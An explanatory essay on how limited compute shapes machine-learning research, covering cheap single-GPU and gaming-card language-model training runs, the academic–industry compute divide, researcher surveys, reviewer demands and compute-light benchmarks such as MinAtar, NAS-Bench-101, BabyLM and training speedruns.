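Geiping and Goldstein tried deeper and narrower transformers, recurrent layers, kinds of attention that need less computation, and several other architectural changes. Nearly all of them reached about the same loss after a day of training. The two had expected to gain most from a better architecture, because researchers had published dozens of supposedly more efficient transformers and a small model seemed the obvious choice for a small compute budget.

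How much a model learns from each token depends on its size and hardly at all on its type. A smaller model gets through more tokens in a day but learns less from each, and the two effects roughly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues had described this trade-off for much larger budgets. One way to improve results despite it is to keep the number of parameters the same and reduce the computation in each step. Removing the bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output), computing predictions only for the missing words, and making a few other small edits together raised the GLUE score by about two points.

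Better data added about one more point. The team took text from a large web collection and discarded passages that the tokenizer could not compress well, which were often fragments of web-page code. They then sorted the rest to put passages with common words first. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, filtering raised accuracy from 79.1 to 79.9 per cent, and sorting raised it to 81.4. Using larger batches towards the end of training raised it to 82.5.

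The biggest effect came from ordinary training settings. On the fastest card in the study, the full recipe scored 78.6. With BERT's original training settings and everything else unchanged, the score fell to 50.2. Three corrections raised it to 78.1: a learning rate that reaches zero within the day, a batch of about 4,000 texts, and no dropout. (Dropout switches off random parts of the network to prevent overfitting, which is not a risk when the model reads each text only once.) The architecture matters here because high learning rates work only if the normalisation layers come before the attention and feed-forward blocks. With BERT's original architecture, the same training settings gave 27.7, worse than no pretraining.

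The paper gives reason for caution about judging new methods from short runs. A recipe tuned for a large budget can produce terrible results on a small one, and the only cause may be that the training schedule never finishes.

Extra compute brought modest gains. The fastest card, an RTX A6000, has about 2.6 times the peak speed of the RTX 2080 Ti, and using it raised the score by 0.3 points. Training on eight A6000s for two days brought the score to 80.6, about level with BERT. RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind that Facebook researchers trained on about a thousand GPUs, scored 85.1 on the same test.

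### What one card can train in 2026

Most current language models generate text instead of filling in gaps, and they train on far more data than BERT did. Li (2026), in *L20-Edu-135M*, trained a 134.5-million-parameter model of this kind on one NVIDIA L20, a data-centre GPU with 48 GB of memory. The model trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, which took about 72 hours, and then on 3 billion tokens of a mixture with more science, mathematics and reference text. By 6ND, the two stages took 1.05 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, almost exactly the one A100-day that the first section used as its unit.

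Li compared L20-Edu-135M, which was trained on one card, with other small models on six tests of school science, common sense and word prediction. It averaged 0.415, higher than the 0.395 of GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 model of similar size. SmolLM-135M, a Hugging Face model of the same size, averaged 0.477 after training on 600 billion tokens, and its successor SmolLM2-135M averaged 0.492 after 2 trillion.

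The paper reports that L20-Edu-135M, the one-card model, reaches 87 per cent of SmolLM-135M's score with 2 per cent of its tokens. This comparison is flattering because five of the six tests are multiple choice with at most four options, so guessing alone would score about 0.29. L20-Edu-135M's margin over guessing is about two thirds of SmolLM-135M's. The two models are level on the harder set of science questions, at 0.287 and 0.288, but on predicting the last word of a passage L20-Edu-135M scores 0.260, below both SmolLM-135M (0.376) and GPT-2 Small (0.308). Educational text seems to have helped more with exam questions than with general language prediction.

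Each number here comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the gap to SmolLM-135M is wide enough that this hardly matters. A few days of training on one GPU can now produce a model somewhat better than the small models of 2019 to 2022, but not one that matches current downloadable models of the same size.

### Puro-2B and the case for gaming cards

A group needs more cards to match a downloadable model. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model that a team at Tsinghua University trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with RTX 5090 gaming cards. The team used 24 cards for ten days and then 96 for another seven, and an investment firm lent some of the hardware. Puro-2B averaged 57.8 across 15 tests of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 60.7 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 2024 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and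 55.1 for its predecessor, Qwen2-1.5B. A shorter version of the run scored just above Qwen2-1.5B.

The team puts the compute cost at $6,900 for the full run and $4,400 for the shorter one. They estimate separately how much each part of the recipe saved:

| Measure | Estimated gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090s | 2.7 times the compute per dollar | rented H200s |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1.34 times | 16-bit arithmetic |
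| MuonH optimiser | 1.19 times | Muon, well tuned |
| Data order and averaging | 2.4 times | randomly ordered data |

Luo and colleagues warn against multiplying these factors, since each has a different baseline. Some are also better supported than others, and the evidence for the saving from 8-bit arithmetic is good. The team used 8-bit numbers for the main matrix multiplications, with a separate scale for every block of 128 values so that one extreme value would not reduce the precision of values in other blocks. More sensitive operations stayed in 16 or 32 bits. Training ran 1.36 times as fast, and the loss rose by less than 0.004 across five model sizes. Matching the quality of 16-bit training would take about 2 per cent more compute, which reduces the net speedup to 1.34 times.

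Muon is a newer alternative to the Adam optimizer, and MuonH is a variant that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant. The learning rate then sets how far a matrix moves relative to its size, which makes a schedule easier to design. The gain of 1.19 was measured on small models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Puro-2B was trained on 700 tokens per parameter, and the team did not have the budget to repeat the comparison at that ratio.

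Data order gave the largest and least certain gain of the three improvements to training itself. In the second phase, the team sorted the text within each source so that the best material came last. Good data normally has little effect at the end because the learning rate is close to zero by then, so the team held the rate constant for a final stretch and averaged six saved versions of the model. This raised the score from 56.0 to 57.8. The factor of 2.4 is the team's estimate, from a fitted curve, of how much more compute a run with randomly ordered data would need to reach the same score. The paper acknowledges that some test questions may have been among the late data. Part of the benefit still looks real, because after fine-tuning the version with ordered data was ahead by about two percentage points on school mathematics problems.

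The hardware saving depends on the price used per GPU-hour. NVIDIA's licence terms keep the RTX 5090 off most public rental platforms, so Luo and colleagues calculated a rate of $0.31 per GPU-hour by spreading their own hardware and electricity costs over five years. They compared it with a public rental price of $4.00 for an H200, so part of the saving comes from owning GPUs rather than renting them. Every additional ten cents per GPU-hour would add about $2,250 to the cost of Puro-2B.

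Gaming cards also took more work. NVIDIA's driver blocks direct transfers between them, so data has to pass through main memory. The team installed a modified driver, which few university clusters would let a student do. This raised the speed of transfers within a server from 31.5 to 56 GB per second in one direction. They also arranged the training so that the cards exchanged as little data as possible. Utilisation was about 73 per cent with 24 cards, but with 96 each card ran a fifth slower.

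The $6,900 covers one successful run of a finished recipe. It leaves out:

- collecting and preparing the data
- the small experiments that guided the choice of data
- the tests of 8-bit arithmetic, optimisers and schedules
- failed runs
- fine-tuning and evaluation
- storage, networking and salaries

The team discloses these exclusions, and the figure is the relevant one for a group that wants to repeat the run with the published data and code. It is a poor guide to the resources needed to develop such a recipe. The team also relied on other people's compute when it compared possible data sources, because it continued training a small Qwen model on each source and tested the results. The rules of *Cramming* would have forbidden this.

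### A language that existing models serve badly

Matching Qwen is demanding, and a group may not need to. Kumaresan and two volunteers wanted a model for Tamil, both in its own script and in the Latin letters that many speakers type. Their model, Agaram 2.5B, has 2.53 billion parameters. They trained it on one server with eight H100s, using 50 billion tokens, which is close to the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. They spent about $13,900 on computing and paid services, including the cost of an earlier, smaller model.

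Part of their advantage came from their tokenizer. Qwen2.5's tokenizer splits a Tamil word into 9.44 tokens on average, and theirs uses 1.55, so the same number of training tokens holds about six times as much Tamil. Adapting an existing model would have meant keeping its tokenizer or retraining part of the model to work with a new one.

On a standard translation test into Tamil, Agaram scored 56.9 out of 100, against 49.2 for Sarvam-1, a model with about 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens in English and ten Indian languages. The comparison favours Agaram somewhat, because its fine-tuning included many translations and Sarvam-1 is a base model. Before fine-tuning, Agaram scored close to chance on knowledge tests, and factual errors remain its main weakness. When the team opened an early chat version to the public for four days, about two thirds of the messages in the first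 two days got a bad answer.

The final pretraining run was a small part of the work. At 40 per cent utilisation, its 7.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP would take eight H100s less than three days and cost roughly $1,500 at the October 2026 rental price. For the earlier model, attempts to start the main run failed for about three weeks because the GPUs stopped communicating with one another or the software could not resume from a saved state. When a run succeeded, the rented server shut down before anyone had copied the last version of the model, and the team had to repeat 4,221 steps.

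### What stays out of reach on one card

Training time is usually the limit. At the best speed that Li measured, an L20 would need about 140 days to process SmolLM-135M's 600 billion tokens and about 470 days for SmolLM2-135M's 2 trillion. The run at that speed used only 25 of the card's 48 GB of memory. Agaram 2.5B is near the upper end of what one card can train. Its training state of about 40 GB would fit on a single H100, which could finish the pretraining in a little over three weeks.

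Memory is the first limit with larger models or smaller cards. Puro-2B's training state would fill the 32 GB of an RTX 5090 and leave no room for activations. Offloading would solve that, but the run took 22,514 GPU-hours, or more than two and a half years on one card.

A budget shortens training only if it pays for many GPUs at once. For $6,900, a group could buy about three RTX 5090s at their launch price, with a little left over for a computer. Training Puro-2B on them would take about ten months, and a server with eight of these cards would take about four. The Tsinghua team used the same number of GPU-hours in under 18 days because it had a share of a large cluster. A department with a shared cluster can therefore complete runs that would be impractical for a student with the same budget and a desktop computer.

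A model that is easy to train on one GPU may be too weak for some experiments. Li tried to improve L20-Edu-135M's mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The model initially solved only 24 of 1,319 school problems, so it rarely received a reward. After training, it solved 21 in one version and 16 in another, drops small enough to be due to chance. A researcher with one GPU would do better to study this kind of training on a model that someone else has pretrained.

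## Does limited compute change what academics study?

A researcher who can't pretrain a good model can still study one that a company has released, and many do. It is hard to tell whether they would have asked different questions with more GPUs, because projects that nobody starts leave no record. People also choose topics out of curiosity, because a grant is available, or because their supervisor already works on them. Researchers have looked for the effect of compute in lists of important models, the wording of abstracts, and surveys, but their conclusions conflict.

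### Who trains the largest models

The clearest change is in who builds large models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that academic labs produced about 65 per cent of the largest notable models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. The largest models were the quarter that had used the most training compute for their time. The paper drew on a database of about 650 notable models. It counted models that had set a new state of the art, mattered historically or attracted unusually many citations, but left out those notable only for having many users, because companies find users far more easily than universities do.

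In 2012, a university lab could set records with ordinary equipment. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) gives the example of AlexNet, an image classifier. Graduate students trained it on a few GPUs, and it beat systems that had used tens of thousands of conventional processors. Ten years later, researchers released 23 models with more than a billion parameters in a single year. Companies made 16 of them without outside partners, and academic institutions made one.

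Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, has more recent figures. Of 95 notable models in 2025, industry produced 87, or 91.6 per cent. Joint teams from industry and academia produced five, and academia alone produced one. These figures cover all notable models, not only the most compute-intensive quarter, so they don't extend the series that fell from 65 to 10 per cent. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list is not a complete count.

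The decline is too large for such details to explain, but it concerns only who trains leading models, which is a small part of what academics do. The list doesn't include other research, such as a student's four years of work on why language models invent facts.

### Hardware and the wording of abstracts

Besiroglu and colleagues also looked at ordinary research papers from NeurIPS 2021, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Teams with at least one author from industry reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. About 30 per cent of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team, so a few giant projects can't account for the whole gap. The sample size is unclear because the chart's caption gives 2,333 papers, about as many as the whole conference, while the methods section describes a random sample of 519, of which only 109 allowed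 an estimate of training compute.

Besiroglu and colleagues studied the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning to see whether academics were leaving compute-heavy topics. To identify compute-heavy work from abstracts, they took papers that presented models trained with at least 10¹⁹ FLOP (roughly one A100-day), listed the most common words in their abstracts, and selected by hand the ones that seemed related to large-scale computing. The selected words include "GPU", "billion", "distributed computing" and "expensive".

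Between 2012 and 2021, a 10 per cent rise in the use of these words in a subfield was associated with a 1.73 per cent fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76 per cent. Use of the words rose by 17.8 per cent on average in academic abstracts and by 33 per cent in industry abstracts.

Word counts are a rough measure of compute use. The list also contains "memory", "latency" and "costs", which are just as likely to appear in a paper about making models more efficient. Besiroglu and colleagues found the same general pattern with other reasonable word lists, which makes the result somewhat more credible, but any such list measures how people describe their work and not how many GPUs they used.

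The academic share of a subfield's papers can fall without any academic changing topic. Suppose a subfield has 100 papers a year, 80 of them by academic-only teams. If companies start publishing another 60, the academic-only share drops to 50 per cent, even though the academics are doing the same work. The share also drops when an academic finds a co-author at a company, perhaps to use its GPUs. Commercial value may also help explain the correlation between heavy compute use and a lower academic share, because companies care about translation and chatbots, and so both publish on them and spend heavily on computing for them. The correlation would look much the same whether scarce compute had pushed academics out or companies had simply moved in.

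### Working on models that companies have trained

Academics have moved towards studying models that industry provides. Between 2019 and 2021, the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT or its close relatives more than tripled to 65, though that was still only about 3 per cent of the conference's papers.

The shift since then has been much larger. Hao and colleagues found that papers about foundation models rose from 2 per cent of accepted papers at the eight conferences they studied in 2022 to 35 per cent in 2024. GPU use per project hardly changed. Much of the field turned to models that are very expensive to train without needing more hardware, because someone else had already paid to train them.

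The same team had GPT-4o mini assign each paper to a phase of model development on the basis of its title and abstract:

| Phase | Share of foundation-model papers |
|---|---|
| Inference (running or examining finished models) | 48.7% |
| Post-training | 36.1% |
| Pretraining | 13.3% |

Pretraining needs the most GPUs, so a shortage of compute would produce a pattern like this one, but other explanations are possible. Even with unlimited compute, the field would need fewer papers that create foundation models than papers that examine them. The shares also combine academic and company papers, and they count only the first phase when an abstract covered several.

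A more direct test is whether the kind of compute researchers get is associated with the kind of work they do. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 papers from across the sciences that cite foundation models. It separated papers that fine-tune or build on a model from those that use it unchanged or only mention it, and identified each paper's funding from its acknowledgements. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to modify a model and more likely to use an open-weight one (a model whose trained weights anyone can download). Papers that acknowledged cloud credits from companies were more likely to use closed models, but no more likely to use or modify models overall.

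Outside researchers cannot examine the internal workings of a model that is available only through an API, which limits the questions they can study. In the Global South, the group of countries with the least public funding in the study, API-only papers rose from 0.4 to 10 per cent of those that used or modified a model. But the findings are associations, and a group's research plans could determine which resources it seeks. A group that plans to modify a model will apply for hardware, while one that wants to send questions to a chatbot will apply for credits. About 44 per cent of the papers had no funding statement.

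Researchers may also use small models because small models are good enough. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly three quarters of the foundation models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than 1 billion parameters, whereas nearly three quarters of those developers were building were larger. The paper gives cost as a plausible reason. But vision models accounted for almost half of the use, and scientists in every field tended to choose models at least three years old. A biologist whose older vision model counts cells in microscope images well enough, for example, may have no reason to replace it.

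### The survey that found people scarcer than compute

The main evidence against a large effect is a mid-2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024). Invitations went to authors from 20 leading journals and conferences and to technical staff in industry found through LinkedIn. The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. About two thirds of those who finished worked in academia and 29 per cent in industry.

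Respondents first thought of the project in which they had contributed most to their field. Ninety per cent said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success. Only 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51 per cent of unique data.

Survey respondents imagined that the budget of their current project had doubled. Fifty-two per cent would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. This question measures what people would buy next, which depends on what they already have. Academics can often use a university cluster for free but can't get a programmer that way.

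Respondents had turned down or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. In the previous two years, 43 per cent had never turned one down because of compute, but 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute. A shortage of compute seems to make projects smaller more often than it stops them. A researcher may keep the same question but test it on a smaller model or fewer datasets.

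Academics did not report significantly fewer GPU-hours than industry researchers for their most compute-intensive project of the past five years. This finding could still be consistent with the fivefold hardware gap at NeurIPS. GPU-hours don't reflect a card's speed, and Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have been using slower cards. The answer options were also broad, with one running from 50,001 to 500,000 GPU-hours, so large differences could fall within a single option. The industry group consisted largely of machine-learning engineers and start-up staff, few of whom had probably trained the largest models.

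In other answers, academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it. But they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their contributions over the next decade.

### Had respondents already chosen questions that fit?

Gelles and colleagues suggest that people choose their field and methods partly by how much compute they have. If those without compute have already moved to questions that don't need much, they will truthfully report that compute isn't holding them back, which would change the meaning of the results.

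The pattern of concern suggests that researchers want different amounts of compute. Concern rose with use and was highest among academics who already used a great deal. If everyone wanted the same amount, the people with the least should have been the most concerned. In the 2021 survey of language researchers, too, people at small companies had few GPUs but the least trouble. One respondent to Gelles and colleagues said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that such areas held several lifetimes' worth of projects.

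One objection is that researchers can also avoid topics that need data or staff they lack, which should hide those shortages too. Yet respondents still gave lack of data as a common reason for turning projects down. I think the objection has only limited force, because a shortage of compute is easier to work around. Nearly every project needs people and most need data, but whole areas of machine learning need very little compute.

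A survey taken once can't show whether the respondents gave anything up. Some will have dropped a topic they wanted to pursue, while others will have preferred theory or small datasets from the start, and new GPUs would change only the first group's research. One way to tell the groups apart would be to compare researchers who narrowly won a large allocation of computer time with those who narrowly missed one, and see whether their topics diverged over the next few years.

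Many researchers had not fully adjusted to limited compute, since 57 per cent had turned down at least one project for lack of it. Self-selection probably explains part of the survey's result, but how much is unknown.

### Does a survey from 2022 still hold?

Most of the responses came in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. Gelles and colleagues concluded that the compute demands of foundation models affected only a small minority of AI researchers. At the conferences that Hao and colleagues studied, papers about such models have since grown from a rarity to about a third of all papers. A new survey of the same conferences would therefore reach many more people who study models that are expensive to train, even if most of them never train one from scratch.

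The choice between hiring people and buying compute is also less clear than it was in 2022, when a group that needed more code had to find a programmer. Groups can now pay for AI agents to do some of that work, so some of the money that respondents wanted to spend on staff might now go to compute.

A shortage of skilled people can partly result from a shortage of GPUs. Even in 2022, heavy users of compute were more likely to call it an important factor in leaving academia. Pay matters too. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* describes universities under pressure from industry offers they can't match, while few can afford the fixed costs of frontier research.

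There are also reasons to think the older result still holds. Open-weight models have improved considerably, and researchers can do a great deal with them on a few GPUs. Trišović and Sivaloganathan cite a 2024 study by Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier which found that scientists' adoption of AI depended mainly on social capital (their contacts and collaborators), not on access to compute. However, that study concerns people who use AI in other sciences, whose needs differ from those of people who develop it.

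I think the survey is still good evidence about AI research as a whole, much of which concerns robotics, theory or applications, but it is weak evidence about research on language models in 2026. The 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues points to a more widespread compute shortage, but it had a tenth as many respondents and no questions about data or staff.

### GPUs, acceptance and citations

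Compute could also influence topics indirectly. If papers with larger experiments are more likely to get into conferences, ambitious students have a reason to avoid questions they can only test on a small scale.

Hao and colleagues report in their introduction that greater access to GPUs goes with higher acceptance rates at eight conferences, but they could compare accepted and rejected papers only at ICLR, the only one of the eight that publishes its rejected papers. Rejected papers there had on average fewer GPUs, less total computing speed and smaller teams. However, the distributions for accepted and rejected papers were very similar, so a few huge projects may account for the difference in averages.

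The sample has other weaknesses. It contained just over 600 rejected or withdrawn papers, and if they gave a GPU count as rarely as the other papers did, the comparison uses only about a hundred of them. The team also removed 123 rejected papers that had reappeared at one of the conferences in the study. This avoided counting papers twice, but it excluded the rejected papers that other reviewers had found good enough to accept.

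Institutions with greater total computing speed tended to produce papers with more citations, though some highly cited work came from places with little computing power. The number of GPUs mattered less. Hao and colleagues name institutional resources, reputation and networks as likely confounders. A well-known university has better hardware, but it also attracts strong students, and other researchers notice its papers sooner. Citations can also lead to better hardware, since a group with a highly cited paper finds it easier to win a grant for GPUs.

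Citation counts also depend on the type of paper. If a team pretrains and releases a model, many of the people who use it will cite the team's paper. Those citations reflect the model's usefulness, and a team that spent the same compute on a more careful comparison of two optimisers could not expect them.

In their study of foundation models across science, Trišović and colleagues compared papers within the same field and year so that differences between fields or years wouldn't distort the results. Since 2020, using a model with ten times as many parameters was associated with 1.2 times as many citations. A hundredfold difference would correspond to only 1.44 times as many. The comparison doesn't account for the authors' reputations or the papers' quality, so the effect of model size itself could be even smaller.

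Hao and colleagues write in their discussion that more GPUs do not inherently lead to more influential research, and in their conclusion that greater GPU power translates into a higher likelihood of publishing in top venues. Their data support the first statement better than the second.

### How much research needs large compute?

Besiroglu and colleagues' best argument for more academic compute is that it would let academics scrutinize companies' models. Companies have commercial reasons not to disclose their models' flaws, while academics, particularly those with tenure, can publish unwelcome results. But this requires working with systems like the ones people use. If universities lose the hardware and engineering skill to run large experiments, the public will have to rely on companies' own accounts. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore want public compute to go first to work that companies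 are likely to neglect, such as interpretability, safety, and models for rare languages or tropical diseases.

More GPUs would solve only part of this problem. According to Stanford HAI, 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were available through an API but not as a download. Academics can't examine the internals of these models without the developer's permission, however many GPUs they have.

Varoquaux and colleagues argue that the field has come to overvalue scale and neglect good problems that don't require it. In one of their applied examples, logistic regression, a simple statistical method that runs on a laptop, matched deep learning at predicting whether epilepsy patients would still have seizures after surgery. In another, methods based on decision trees are faster and more accurate than neural networks on the kind of tables that businesses keep. In a third, a robot that could serve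 dishes relied on a 2016 image network with only 11 million parameters. They also list open questions that a small group can study, including how to tell when a model's confidence is justified and how to learn about cause and effect.

The examples show that much useful research is possible on small budgets, but not that small budgets are enough for research on large general-purpose models. The paper doesn't claim that scale is never useful. Much of the disagreement comes from people having different research in mind. The number of patients in the dataset matters far more than the number of GPUs for predicting surgical outcomes, while compute is the main constraint on studying how the choice of pretraining data affects a large model's behaviour.

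Even where compute limits what academics study, more of it might not widen their choice of topics. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, point out that academics whose promotion depends on grants have reason to study whatever will get funded. In the 2025 fiscal year, the US National Science Foundation's total funding held steady, but it made about 20 per cent fewer new grants, and the success rate of applications fell from 26 to 19 per cent. If access to a new cluster depends on the same few national priorities, the cluster could make research more uniform. Allen and Taufer raise this as a concern and call for evidence on whether it is happening.

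National computing resources also tend to go to institutions that already do a lot of research. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 per cent of users and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Gelles and colleagues had similarly warned that a programme open to everybody could widen the gap between heavy users and the rest if heavy users are the keenest to apply for more.

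### Reviewers who ask for larger experiments

Academics who are content with small models still have to satisfy reviewers. Varoquaux and colleagues write that reviewers ask for large-scale experiments, which pushes projects beyond what most university labs can afford. They cite one example, a public review of a paper on calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy), in which the reviewer wondered whether the problem "would vanish as the data and model become larger" and asked for a demonstration. One respondent in Gelles and colleagues' study complained that reviewers often reject papers for limited experiments when a lack of compute caused the limits.

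These anecdotes don't show how often reviewers ask for larger experiments. Hao and colleagues cite an analysis of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2022 in which review scores depended mainly on how novel and clear the paper seemed. But when reviewers do ask for larger experiments, running them can take a lot of compute. Repeating a one-day run on one A100 with a compute-optimal model ten times larger would take 25 days on four A100s, and conferences usually give authors only a week or two to respond.

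The calibration reviewer's question was scientifically reasonable, because readers may be about to use a larger model and will want to know if the problem disappears there. Varoquaux and colleagues reply that solving a problem found only in small models is still valuable, because it lets people use a cheaper model. They propose that reviewers should not demand experiments that cost more than those already in the paper. This rule would protect small groups, but if followed strictly, it would also stop a reviewer from asking a well-funded team for one larger run that could settle the question.

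The Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) asks reviewers to bear in mind that most researchers have no access to large-scale compute, according to the guidelines that Hao and colleagues collected. It accepts that some small-scale results will later fail on larger models, but tells reviewers to take a chance on them anyway, because otherwise the results that hold up would never get published. The reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML had no specific advice on the subject.

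## How does limited hardware affect the choice of benchmarks?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with agreed data and an agreed way of scoring, which lets researchers compare methods from different groups. The compute it takes is the product of four numbers:

cost = cost of one run × tasks × methods × seeds

Comparing five methods on ten tasks with five seeds takes 250 runs. If each run takes two hours on one GPU, a group with four GPUs needs about five days. If each run takes a day, the group needs two months. It can reduce the number of methods, tasks or seeds, or the length of each run, but fewer tasks make the result less general and fewer seeds make it less certain. Copying a rival method's published scores takes no compute, but the comparison is fair only if the settings were the same.

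Researchers with limited hardware can usually save compute most easily by using less of it per run, so datasets that need little compute stay in use for a long time. CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, dates from 2009. Thousands of research projects still use it each year, according to *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024).

### The price of 57 Atari games

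In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a standard benchmark is a set of 57 Atari video games from around 1980. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) calculates the computing time this benchmark requires. Training on one game takes about five days on a Tesla P100, an older data-centre GPU, and researchers commonly report at least five runs per game. Five runs on all 57 games take 57 × 5 × 5 = 1,425 GPU-days (34,200 GPU-hours), or almost a year on four P100s.

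Rainbow, a 2018 method, combines six improvements to DQN, an earlier network that learned to play Atari games from the screen. To find out which improvements matter, researchers remove them one at a time. At 34,200 GPU-hours per version, testing Rainbow and its six reduced versions would take 239,400 GPU-hours, before any search for hyperparameters.

Obando-Ceron and Castro asked whether a poorer laboratory would have reached the same conclusions. They repeated the study on four classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and on MinAtar, which reduces five Atari games to a 10 × 10 grid. Each control problem ran on an ordinary CPU in under two hours. A MinAtar run took 12 to 14 hours on a P100 GPU, so testing one method on all five games with ten seeds takes about 650 GPU-hours, roughly a fiftieth of the Atari total.

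The small tasks supported the main conclusion that combining all six improvements gives the best method overall, although the value of each one varied from game to game. The exception was distributional learning, in which the network predicts the whole range of possible future rewards and not just their average. It had helped on Atari, but adding it to DQN hurt performance on some of the small tasks, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes improved performance.

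The small experiments also showed that squared error did much better in every small environment than DQN's usual Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. Obando-Ceron and Castro then tried both losses on 60 Atari games with two optimisers, Adam and the older RMSProp. Squared error with Adam clearly beat the original combination of Huber loss and RMSProp. With RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to do better, which may explain why DQN's designers chose it.

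That confirmation took 144,000 GPU-hours, based on four combinations, 60 games and five seeds at five days a run, and Castro belonged to Google's Brain team. The two researchers also knew the right answer about Rainbow in advance, and they concede that revisiting a discovery is easier than making one. A student with only the small tasks might have seen distributional learning fail on one of them and dropped it.

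Later suites need less compute. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) picked five Atari games, called Atari-5, whose scores predict a method's median score over all 57 to within about 10 per cent. Running the five games with five seeds would take 3,000 P100-hours. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built a faster game, Craftax. An Atari emulator normally runs on the CPU, so the GPU is idle much of the time. Craftax, a survival game, runs on the GPU alongside the network, and a billion steps of its simpler version take less than an hour on one GPU.

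Obando-Ceron and Castro ask reviewers not to dismiss work that uses small environments. In their experience, a new reinforcement-learning method had little chance of acceptance at a major conference without results on Atari or a similarly compute-intensive suite of simulated robots.

### Looking up results instead of training

In architecture search, a program designs neural networks automatically. It proposes a design, trains it, checks its accuracy and proposes another, perhaps thousands of times. For NAS-Bench-101 (2019), Ying, Klein and colleagues did the training in advance for every design in a limited family of about 423,000. They trained each one on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four run lengths, which took more than 100 years of TPU time. Results from the roughly five million trained models are in a public table.

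Researchers testing a search program can now look up a design's accuracy in that table. This needs no GPU, so they can repeat a search hundreds of times to see how much luck matters. The table already contains the best design, at about 94.3 per cent test accuracy, so researchers compare search programs by how little simulated training time they need to find a good design, not by whether they set a new accuracy record. In the original comparison, evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, both outperformed random search.

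NAS-Bench-101 is a table of results for 423,000 neural network designs. Google trained the networks once, and small groups have used the results since then without repeating the training. But the table can't help a researcher test a new kind of layer, because none of the designs includes it.

### Limiting the text

The BabyLM Challenge limits how much text a language model may learn from. One aim is to find out why children need so much less language than machines do. *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) announces three tracks for the 2026 competition. The limit is 100 million words for the Strict track and 10 million for Strict-small, according to the organisers' website, BabyLM Challenge. Strict entrants may also train on images, provided the words stay within the limit. In the Multilingual track, entrants choose their own mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese.

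The rules don't specify any hardware, and one GPU is enough to take part. At 1.3 tokens per word, ten passes over 100 million words come to 1.3 billion tokens. Training a 100-million-parameter model on that many tokens would take under two hours on an A100, according to the 6ND formula and assuming 40 per cent utilisation.

Limiting data does not limit compute, however, because a group with more GPUs could still train a larger model or go over the same text many more times. In the 2024 round, the organisers found a strong relationship between the compute an entrant had used and its average score. The winner, GPT-BERT, also used a better training method, which combined predicting the next word with filling in missing ones. From 2025, the organisers allowed only ten passes over the text.

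The BabyLM Challenge has no running record of results because its tests change. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* describes new evaluation tasks and an extra track in which a small model learns from feedback from a larger teacher model.

In another contest, built on the small training program nanochat, data is scarce but compute is not. Its leading entry in April 2026 trained an ensemble of models for 68 hours on four machines with eight H100s each. That is about 2,200 GPU-hours, or $6,000 at the October rental price.

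### Racing to a target

A speedrun fixes the hardware and the target result, and the fastest training run wins. For CIFAR-10, the target is 94 per cent accuracy on one A100. Jordan reached it in 3.29 seconds in 2024, and the code's repository, *cifar10 airbench*, lists a later run of 2.59 seconds. Reaching 96 per cent takes 27 seconds, against seven minutes for a standard network. Training with a hundred seeds therefore takes 46 minutes instead of almost 12 hours.

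The contest also led to a better version of a common training trick. To get more variety from a set of photographs, researchers randomly choose whether to mirror each one every time the network sees it. The network may therefore see the same version of a picture several times in a row. Jordan's method chooses the first version at random and then alternates between the two. It beat random mirroring in every case where mirroring helped.

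The best-known contest for language models is the NanoGPT speedrun. BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* includes a copy of the rules from November 2024. Contestants train a model on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, until its loss on held-out text is at most 3.28. They may use up to 124 million parameters on each token and may not change the data pipeline except for the batch size. Official times are for a machine with eight H100s. The time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 39.9 seconds after nearly a hundred records. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported 6.7 seconds in October 2026.

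Renting eight H100s for 6.7 seconds costs about four cents, and a hundred attempts at the previous record's speed would cost about $24, plus setup time. Getting an eight-GPU machine at all is a much bigger obstacle than the money, since the typical respondent to the 2024 survey had only four GPUs.

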